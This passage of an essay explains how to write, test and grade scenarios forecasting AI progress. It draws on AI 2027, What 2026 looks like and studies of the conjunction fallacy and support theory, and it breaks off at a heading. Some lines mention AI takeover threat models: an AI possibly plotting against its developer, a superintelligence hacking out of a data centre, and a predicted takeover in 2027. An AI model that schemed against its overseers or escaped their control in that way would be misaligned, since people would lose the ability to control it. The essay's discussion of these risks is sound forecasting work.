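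The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits him with the fun parts and the rest of the team with the boring ones. Dividing the work this way gives the people who decide what happens less reason to pick the more exciting event. But someone polishing a sentence can easily turn "might" into "does", so the forecasters should compare the final version with their draft.

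The team put most of its evidence in footnotes, expandable boxes and research supplements. It invented a leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. Readers can later check whether the real gap was that size, but they can't check whether the team would have picked the right company.

After publication, the AI Futures Project offered readers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. About 15 people sent in scenarios, most of them poor. In one, life stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved happily to global government. Kokotajlo thought either could happen, but marked them down as implausible.

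An easier way to start, he suggests, is to accept *AI 2027* up to the first event that seems wrong and continue differently from there. The writer can borrow the existing research but still has to state exactly where they disagree. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), which Steven Veld wrote with help from the team, is shorter, at about 6,000 words. It ends each period with a diagram of the AI race so readers can keep track of who is ahead.

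### *A History of the Future*

The AI Futures Project named three existing scenarios that would have deserved its $2,500 prize. One was *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* by the blogger L Rudolf L, published in three parts covering 2025–2027, 2027–2030 and 2030–2040. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he would love to see more work of that quality. He liked that it went period by period and covered politics, ordinary people's lives and the reasons AI kept improving.

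It also makes very different assumptions from *AI 2027*. According to an Astral Codex Ten summary quoted on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, the takeoff is extremely slow and L Rudolf L assumes researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, which leaves more room for other subjects. One reader, who spent almost 90 minutes on the three parts, came away thinking that governments need to plan for the people whose work AI will be able to do, whereas readers of *AI 2027* are more likely to worry that AI will kill them.

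A single sentence in a future history can prompt a reader to write another history. L Rudolf L wrote that anyone with an AI subscription would find it much easier to attack existing software in 2026. A commenter on the AI Impacts workshop page couldn't see how millions of highly skilled AI agents could coexist with such vulnerable software on the internet, and wrote an alternative history of 2025–2040 to work it out.

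### Forecasts and fiction

Some critics dismiss *AI 2027* as science fiction. Kokotajlo answers that his team, unlike most novelists, was trying to guess correctly, though he accepts that *AI 2027* also entertains people and persuades some of them that AI is dangerous. The difference is real, but readers can't see a writer's intentions, so they can instead check whether the writer gives dates, numbers and reasons.

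Dates help most when people disagree. If two people have each written a page, they can find the year in which their histories diverge. One may expect AI to start improving itself explosively in the fourth year, while the other expects it to change the economy gradually. They then know what to argue about and roughly when they will learn who was right. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, can't be tested this way because it has no dates. Kokotajlo also complains that Amodei simply assumes AI will be aligned.

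But a dated history can skip the hard parts as easily as a novel can. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a post predicting what would happen in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Kokotajlo was disappointed that it included so little about how companies would make AI safe or who would control it.

Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news, doubts many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but likes its fictional format, and defends it by comparing it to *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about climate change. Sun argues that plenty of people already write policy reports, so a new style may get readers to consider futures they would otherwise ignore. Sun thinks dates are useful but not strictly necessary, and suggests that beginners could cover a single subject, such as jobs.

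Fiction also has more room for strange events, since a novelist can build a whole book around one. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few of them. A story about a character can also include details that would look odd in a forecast, such as how quiet the tax examiner's house has become.

Planners who want to compare policies and forecasters who want to learn from mistakes need a dated history. A character-led story is more useful for readers who already accept the trends but can't imagine living with them. Its writer should tell readers which events are forecasts and which are there for the story.

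### Checking a draft

Whichever form a writer chooses, every important event needs a cause. A quick test is to add "because" after the event and see whether the draft already contains the rest of the sentence. In *What 2026 looks like*, a chip shortage eases in 2024 because manufacturers have had time to build new factories. A shortage returns in 2026 because AI assistants have become useful and demand has jumped. Without that explanation, readers could not have judged whether the second shortage was likely.

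Quantities have to agree from one year to the next. By 2025 in the same story, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a giant model by a factor of ten since 2020, and computation costs a tenth as much. Training that would have cost $1 billion should therefore cost $10 million, which is the figure Kokotajlo gives. The sizes of the models fit less well. In 2023 the largest have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet in 2025 models have "trillions". Companies could have built much larger models early in 2025, but Kokotajlo doesn't mention it. A table with one row per year would have shown the gap.

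The people and organisations in the story also have to respond to one another. The AI Futures Project recommends asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company could double its profits by breaking a promise, the draft should explain why it keeps the promise. A commenter objected that this test is useless for leaders such as President Trump, who may act on ego or whim. But actors can still behave out of ignorance or fail to coordinate under this test, as long as the writer explains why. The draft can therefore have a president start a trade war over an insult if it includes the insult.

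Finally, writers should mark their guesses. This is hard to do inside a story, where a line like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be tedious to read, but the numbers can go in notes and boxes. It also helps to separate guesses about events that could go either way from facts the writer hasn't looked up. The day after posting *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo learned that China's chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year, which he might have found with an hour's research. Katja Grace also pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media. He left both passages in place and added dated or signed corrections, so readers can still see what he first believed.

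### Scenario scrutiny

Writers can also use a story to test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo, asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a problem. Scenario planners, by contrast, usually explore many futures to prepare for each.

Some proposals fail because they have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find, when they try to write a scene of the first meeting, that they haven't decided who attends or what the attendees vote on. Other proposals don't say what happens after they succeed. Turner and Kokotajlo quote the writer Gwern Branwen's question for people who want to beat China to AGI, "Then what?" If China is a year behind and now racing to catch up, the winner has to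 decide what to do with that year. It could sabotage China's computers, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth.

The team's own plan failed the test at first. While writing what became *AI 2040*, they wanted the United States and China to pause before either built a superhuman coder. Then they realised that neither country could check whether the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what they want governments to do now.

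Retraining displaced workers, the most popular policy among the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, is a harder case. Turner and Kokotajlo consider it a bad response to AI that can do all knowledge work, because AI may soon do the new jobs as well. Suppose the payroll clerk's office closes in 2031, and the clerk trains for a year and becomes a care aide in 2032. If robots still can't do that work in 2040, the policy has succeeded, and wages for care aides may even have risen sharply, as in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. If robots can do it by 2034, the clerk gets two years of work for one year of training. Supporters of retraining therefore need to forecast how far robots will lag behind office software before they can tell whether it is a good policy.

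The test can also be unfair to modest policies. Turner and Kokotajlo imagine a law that makes AI companies pay for any harm they cause, then place it in late 2027 of their own scenario. The law makes almost no difference there, because OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI that may be plotting against it and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. But the law's supporters may be worried about criminals misusing AI while courts still work, and it could help a great deal in that case. For a modest policy, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest imagining a scenario in which it matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it.

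Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should insist on seeing one, but having one doesn't earn the builder the contract. A writer can also pass by assuming whatever the policy needs, which is Friedman's complaint about *AI 2040*. Still, people who oppose such plans have to answer the same questions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that anyone who expects the world to "muddle through" should write down what that would look like.

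### One sentence about 2033, rewritten

Many articles about AI include predictions like this invented one: "By 2033, AI will have transformed office work, and governments will be struggling to keep up." This prediction would be very hard to prove wrong, because some office work will have changed and someone will think that a government is struggling.

A writer can make the sentence checkable by picking one job, one country and one law. The job could be payroll clerk, for example, and the country the United States. In this scenario, AI able to do nearly all office work arrives in January 2030, the 25th percentile date in the invented forecast, and the company starts selling it in March 2031. A first draft might say that half of American payroll clerks' jobs are gone by May 2033.

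That number doesn't survive a check. Suppose that a clerk with the new AI can do the work of four, and that the total amount of payroll work stays the same. If a share x of the work moves to the new system, the country needs 1 − 0.75x as many clerks. Halving their number means moving two-thirds of the work in 26 months. Even on the fastest adoption curve from Korinek and colleagues, use takes three and a half years to rise from 10% to 60%. A 30% fall in jobs means moving 40% of the work, which is still quick but easier to believe if the first buyers already use AI. The revised passage might read:

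> In January 2030 an American company builds AI that can do nearly all office work (assumed). It keeps the system for its own research until March 2031, then starts selling it (guess). Payroll contractors buy it first, because they already use AI and compete on price. They offer to run hospitals' payrolls for half the current cost, and many hospitals close their own payroll offices. By May 2033 the United States has 30% fewer payroll clerks than in May 2026 (predicted, with an 80% interval from 10% to 55%). In September 2032, shortly before the presidential election, Congress extends unemployment benefits to 52 weeks (guess). A clerk who lost a job in June 2032 runs out of money in June 2033, and Congress has still not voted on a longer extension.

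The interval applies only if AI arrives in January 2030, and it would have to be wider if the date were uncertain. The passage covers far less than the original sentence, but readers can now disagree with a particular date, price or percentage. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment in each occupation every May, so anyone will be able to check the 30% if the Bureau continues to do this.

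A good critic would still ask why, if the AI is so cheap, the company that built it doesn't sell payroll services itself and keep the contractors' profit. Perhaps hospitals want a contractor they can sue when the pay is wrong, and the AI company doesn't want to be sued. If the writer believes that, the next draft should say so.

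## How detail misleads writers and readers

The revised passage about payroll clerks is much easier to check than the sentence it replaced, but also much less likely to come true. It would be wrong if AI arrived in 2031, or if Congress voted for 39 weeks of benefits instead of 52. Each added detail is another way for the story to be wrong. Yet readers will probably believe the passage more readily than a bare claim that the United States will have fewer payroll clerks in 2033, because the passage explains how the jobs disappear.

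### Why a cause makes an event seem likelier

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which of two statements was more probable, 85% of the undergraduates chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller", even though the first can only be true if the second is too.

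Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. But when the researchers changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. The error also appeared in a game that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up on successive rolls of a die. Of those who played for real money, 65% picked a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence that it contained, even though the shorter one comes up whenever the longer one does.

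The experiment closest to scenario writing took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

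The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first estimate how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, then don't lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that the cause won't happen. In another of their problems, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at any age. When the problem paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the causal link, the share fell to 29%.

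These experiments don't show how often people make the mistake, since the researchers designed the problems to produce it. The Istanbul answers also don't show which group was wrong. The first group may have guessed too low because they overlooked an invasion, in which case the story was a useful reminder, or the second group may have guessed too high because they found the story too convincing.

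A reader can test a scenario by removing the causes and estimating how likely the outcome is on its own. If "half of payroll offices close by 2033" seems less likely than the same closures following a price war between contractors, the story has misled the reader. Thinking in numbers of cases instead of percentages may help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

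A forecaster could likewise imagine 100 versions of 2033, count those with a price war, and then count how many of these also have the closures. We don't know whether this works as well for imaginary futures as for men in a health survey.

### Possibilities that nobody describes

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to explain the victory as well made no further difference.

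In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record, so the effect doesn't always occur. Carroll explains the effect by the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A long scenario makes one future very easy to bring to mind.

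Describing one future in detail also leaves the others vague. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H)/(s(H) + s(A)), where s is how strong the evidence for each one seems. Dividing a description into specific possibilities, which the theory calls unpacking, generally increases its support.

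Suppose a detailed story about closed payroll offices has a support of 6, and "something else happens" has a support of 4. The reader gives the story a probability of 6/10, or 60%. The writer then replaces "something else happens" with an investment slump, a war over Taiwan and a law against automated payroll, which have a total support of 9. The story's probability falls to 6/15, or 40%, although the reader has learned nothing new about payroll offices.

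Experts are susceptible too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
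| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the total should have been 100%. The physicians apparently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the other three. The problem disappeared with only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, half gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and the other half gave a 21% chance of dying, which adds up to 99%.

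Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when they also named four more serious conditions.

A scenario has this problem if it describes one future in thirty pages and all the others in one sentence. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities in similar detail. For the payroll clerk, that would mean a page each on the office closing, the office shrinking and the office hiring.

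### What scenario exercises do to forecasters

Writing more futures can make forecasts less accurate, according to experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Econlib (2006), drawing on Tetlock's book on political forecasting, reports that experts imagined many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

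The effect was strongest among specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, open-minded people who usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory. The foxes may have found it easier to think of a plausible route to every outcome, while the theorists dismissed outcomes that seemed odd. This is a serious warning for AI forecasters, because the people best able to write detailed scenarios may also be the most likely to believe too many of them.

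If a forecaster writes down probabilities for outcomes that can't occur together, a total above 100% is easy to spot. Dividing each probability by the total brings the sum to 100%. If the total is 158%, for example, an outcome at 60% becomes 38%. This doesn't help if the exercise inflated some probabilities more than others, so the forecaster should also look at the estimates from before the exercise.

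Scenarios can also help. In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share after working with scenarios. People are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, so wider ones are usually an improvement. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios offset one bias with another, because a vivid story persuades people to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

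These experiments had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study had one and found the opposite. Psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that the MBA students also knew their subjects better, which could explain the difference.

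Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts on real decisions. At workshops on American freight transport, managers and planners judged proposed investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and then heard about the others. In the two workshops where the researchers measured confidence, more than half of the judgments changed, but overall confidence hardly did, going from 0.811 to 0.814 at one of them. The experts mostly came to favour an investment more if it was useful in the scenario they had studied, and less if it wasn't. After seeing several scenarios, they preferred more flexible investments. This study had no control group either, but it suggests a danger in reading only one scenario, because an official who has read only *AI 2027* may come to prefer whatever policy would have helped in that scenario.

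Adding an opposite story may not be enough. In experiments from *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw two opposing scenarios made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original one and were more confident in them. Someone who reads a utopia next to a catastrophe may simply favor one of them. A third scenario in which AI spreads slowly and most people muddle along might reduce the contrast, though these experiments didn't test that.

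Training seems to help. *Better forecasting* describes a project in which less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or developing scenarios, improved participants' forecasts. The scenario course taught people to imagine best and worst cases and to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. That check may explain why these forecasters did better than Tetlock's experts.

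The mixed results make more sense if widening a range and judging how likely a story is are separate tasks. A forecaster who reads a scenario in which a third of payroll clerks lose their jobs can realize that an estimate of 5% to 10% is too narrow, even if they don't think the scenario is likely.

### Ten steps at 80%

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake. They list every step a scenario requires, give each a probability, and multiply, which is correct only if the steps are independent. For ten steps that each have an 80% chance, this gives 0.8^10, or about 11%, which looks like a refutation of the scenario.

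Suppose instead that the steps share a cause, such as whether AI becomes good at messy real-world work, and that there is a 50% chance it does. Each step has a 98% chance of happening if it does and a 62% chance if it doesn't, so each still has an 80% chance overall. The chance of all ten happening is then (0.98^10 + 0.62^10)/2, or about 41%, nearly four times as high as if the steps were independent.

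The early steps are evidence about the later ones. The first step has an 80% chance. If it happens, the world is more likely to be the favourable kind, so the chance of the second rises to 84%. By the sixth step it is 95%, and by the tenth 97%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 41% chance that all ten steps happen. A forecaster who uses 80% for every step ignores the evidence from the earlier ones.

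The same condition applies to the invented AI bill with a 36% chance of becoming law and surviving in court. That figure is right only if the chance of a signature is for a bill that the legislature has passed, and the chance of surviving in court is for a bill that the governor has signed.

Dependence between two events can also lower the chance that both happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies cut their office staff by half, and a 50% chance that Congress leaves AI alone. If these are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If mass layoffs would make Congress act, it could be 5%.

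Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. Someone can split each of the ten steps in two, give all twenty an 80% chance, and get about 1%, although nothing about the world has changed. The list may also include steps that aren't necessary. If four independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 37%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probability through scenarios, an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways.

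A long list of similar percentages is suspicious, especially if nobody has explained what each one assumes. The forecaster should estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have happened, multiply these together, and add the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes. It also helps to estimate the outcome directly. If the direct estimate is 40% and the step-by-step estimate is 1%, one of them needs to change.

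### One path among many

Scenario writers have a reasonable reply to this arithmetic. When Jasmine Sun of jasmi.news raised the problem of multiplying probabilities, Kokotajlo agreed that *AI 2027* was extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. He described it as one branch of a tree of possible futures. He still expects the real future to resemble it broadly, and thinks people learn something from writing and reading such a story. He would like others to add branches, because readers who see several possible futures are less likely to think that one is certain.

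The reply is right that exact truth is too strict a test. A history of the next five years could still be good if it named the wrong senator as chair of a committee. But how likely a story is to broadly resemble what happens depends on how its details are connected. The table uses the same two sets of ten steps and treats each step as a detail that may turn out right or wrong.

| Details that turn out right | Independent | Shared cause |
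|---|---|---|
| All ten | 11% | 41% |
| At least eight | 68% | 60% |
| Five or fewer | 3% | 16% |

If the details are independent, the story will almost certainly contain an error but will probably be mostly right. The shared cause makes a perfect story more likely, but it also makes a story that is at least half wrong about five times as likely. AI scenarios are closer to the second case, because so much in them depends on how quickly AI improves. If the assumed pace is wrong, the jobs, elections and treaties that follow from it may be wrong too. A writer who checks details one at a time may therefore be too confident that the scenario is broadly right.

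A single path usually leaves out surprises, so it isn't a random sample of the futures its writer considers possible. "Broad similarity" is also so vague that a scenario's supporters could claim success after almost any outcome. The writer can fix this by stating before publication which features matter. For the payroll passage, these might be whether AI able to do nearly all office work is on sale by the end of 2032 and whether the number of clerks has fallen by at least 10%, while the name of the first customer needn't count.

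### The 2028 story that alarmed investors

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some people read *AI 2027* as a statement of what will happen, though he thinks most don't. Many people also read the year in its title as a deadline. Another scenario, published in February 2026, may have affected the stock market even though its writers had said it was not a prediction.

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah wrote "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a memo from June 2028. The firm published the 7,000-word piece on February 22, 2026. In the story, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune*, AI has displaced huge numbers of white-collar workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%.

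The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Several companies the memo named did especially badly. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM fell 13% and that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%.

The memo was only one possible cause. Another column on TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, although its writer thought fear of AI mattered more. Investors were already nervous about AI, and other news could have hurt the same companies. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the week's dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

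The memo probably contributed to the falls, especially in the companies it named, but we can't tell from these reports how much. Comparing those companies with similar ones the memo didn't name would be a better test.

A fall in prices doesn't prove that investors misread the memo either. If reading the memo led them to think a 38% crash was three percentage points more likely, a fall of about 1.1% would be reasonable (0.03 × 0.38). Some may have been reminded of a risk they had overlooked, as support theory would predict. Others may have thought the story was nonsense but sold because they expected everyone else to sell. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal later that week.

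Writers should still include a disclaimer, though the memo suggests that it has limited effect against a vivid story. When a headline or summary gives a date without a probability, readers should find the writer's own estimate before changing their plans.

### Futures that seem settled

A detailed scenario may also narrow what people argue about. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on AI's present harms. They argue that all three movements behind these texts present AI's path as already determined, so policy debate focuses on extreme scenarios and overlooks more democratic and flexible ways to govern AI.

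The paper's own reading partly contradicts this. It describes MIRI as wanting countries to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which would be pointless if AI's path were fixed. It also says that DAIR doesn't think AI is inevitable and wants people to be free to refuse it. A close reading of three texts can't show that any legislature considered fewer options because of them. Researchers could look for that effect by counting the policies that witnesses and legislators discuss before and after a famous scenario appears.

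*AI 2040* shows how detail could narrow the options readers consider. Readers who spend an hour comparing its five plans may not notice that nationalising the AI companies isn't among them. A writer can reduce this risk by asking people with different politics what they would do in the same situation and listing the options the story leaves out.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes people who think AI will certainly transform society from those who think it probably will. The idea that technology accelerates towards a known end is old. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams generalised the growth of coal output into a law of progress, and predicted that by 2025 or earlier the pace of technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge claimed that people could be surer that a technological singularity was coming than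 of how it would happen.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful in 2009. He wrote that for technology to carry humanity beyond its present form, current trends have to continue and superintelligence has to be possible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed. AI has improved enormously since then, which makes a great transformation look much more probable. It still isn't inevitable, since governments could stop the largest training runs.

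Fisher and Severini argue that believing superintelligence is inevitable creates pressure to build it first. A company that expects a rival to build it anyway may see little reason to hold back. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy making it happen to write about it. This fits the argument, but they could also expect rapid progress because they see it in their own work.

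Writers often make an event sound inevitable by saying that AI arrives or spreads, without mentioning anyone's decisions. "AI takes over payroll" leaves out at least three: a company sells the system, a hospital buys it, and a regulator allows it. The writer should name whoever makes each decision and ask what would happen if they refused. If other people would soon do the same thing, the event may be close to certain, and the writer can explain why.

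### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts help bring about the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The improvements still had to be technically possible, but the forecast helped companies and investors decide how much improvement to aim for.

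AI forecasts could work in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues note that predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, while predictions of slow progress may discourage investment or make people complacent. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he sometimes loses sleep worrying that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money, and cite the race with China it describes to justify cutting corners on safety. He defends publishing it by arguing that companies would find another excuse, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. Nobody seems to have measured whether the scenario changed any company's spending or behaviour, so both the worry and the defence are guesses.

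Sun also asked whether reading stories about AI takeover might teach AI models to take over. Kokotajlo thinks that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depends on not having read them.

When publishing a forecast changes the odds, the forecaster has to account for that effect in the published number. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a reckless race between AI companies without a forecast, and publishing a probability p raises the chance to 0.4 + 0.3p. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the real chance becomes 52%. To be correct after publication, the forecast must satisfy p = 0.4 + 0.3p, so p is about 57%. If publication instead frightens governments into acting and lowers the chance to 0.4 − 0.3p, the correct forecast is about 31%. The 0.3 is invented, and a real forecaster would struggle to estimate how much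 publication changes the odds.

A warning that succeeds can therefore look mistaken. If *AI 2027* helped persuade governments to slow AI down, its critics could cite the uneventful years that followed as proof that there had been no danger. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he hopes people will see the dangers and steer away from them.

These effects deserve particular attention when the people who can cause an event are also the forecast's main audience. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. For example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance of a race if governments do nothing and 20% if the United States and China agree on inspections, rather than publishing only a single figure of 40%. Officials can then see how the chance of a race depends on what governments do, and a company that cites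 the 60% to justify racing has to explain why it isn't asking for inspections.

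## Checking a scenario against events

Any long scenario about AI will probably turn out partly right, so its admirers and critics can both find evidence for their view. Grading it fairly requires rules that don't depend on the grader's opinion of it. Several people have tried to grade two scenarios that Kokotajlo helped to write, *What 2026 looks like* from 2021 and *AI 2027* from 2025. Their grades depend a good deal on which claims they counted and how they weighted them.

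### How to grade a scenario

The grader should list the scenario's claims before looking up what happened. Someone who already knows the outcome will notice the sentences that came true and may interpret vague ones to fit it. A second person, or a language model trained before the events, could make the list instead.

The list should also include what evidence would settle each claim. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) does something similar for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and gives what would reverse each verdict.

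The grader should grade timing separately from direction. The payroll passage predicted 30% fewer American payroll clerks in May 2033 than in May 2026. If the fall reaches 30% in May 2035 instead, "right, but two years late" is more useful to a planner than "wrong". The prediction was also conditional on AI able to do office work existing by January 2030. If it doesn't exist by then, the grader should set the prediction aside.

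Some claims also matter more than others. The Aschenbrenner scorecard has one clear miss in eight, the prediction that open-source models would fade, but its writer thinks that miss undermines the essay's central argument about geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a more extreme case, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need and when the industry could afford it. Most of the report's assumptions held up, including the unpopular one that more computation would keep improving AI, so it would score very well if each assumption counted equally. But it underestimated how quickly better algorithms would make each unit of computation more useful, and its date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late.

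Finally, the grader should compare the scenario with a simple baseline, such as no change or the old trend continuing. Suppose the number of payroll clerks falls by 18%. The payroll passage was right about the direction, and 18% is inside its 80% interval of 10% to 55%. But if the number was already falling by 2% a year, a forecast that ignored AI and extended that trend for seven years would have given 13%, which is closer to 18% than the passage's 30%.

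### *What 2026 looks like*

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions in Kokotajlo's first scenario for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Predictions | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's total row misprints the 9 and the 7 as 8 and 6.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Some decline is natural, since each year's story assumed the earlier ones had happened. Kokotajlo still got more than half of the 35 predictions right, which is impressive given that he wrote them more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

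The evaluator spent about an hour on the grades, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Each prediction also got a difficulty score, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Every prediction Kokotajlo got wrong scored at least 3. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society, and the evaluator thought they tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

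For a baseline, the evaluator used an earlier grading of Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 according to the post, although the figures in its table give 1.34. The evaluator admits that the comparison is unfair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A better baseline would be a forecast that only extended the trends of 2021, but nobody wrote one down at the time.

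Some of the claims, such as that in 2022 "the hype is building", are too vague for two graders to agree on. Kokotajlo had predicted that the internet would split into separate political camps. In the comments, he conceded that an event involving Mormons "totally didn't happen", then joked that things might be basically on track anyway, because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social. He immediately gave the counterexample that Twitter still had plenty of left-wing users.

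The evaluator also tried to automate the work with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The model proposed 29 predictions, and the evaluator accepted 23 of them, including two the evaluator had missed. The model's correctness scores differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 2. It had no web access, and it confidently graded a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future.

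There doesn't seem to be a similar count for the scenario's last two years. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate", but that is an overall impression. Kokotajlo told a reader that his main change to 2025 and 2026 would be to put less emphasis on AI playing video games. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. His most important prediction, an AI takeover in 2027, was in the part he never published, so the table omits it.

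### *AI 2027* at 65%, then 75%

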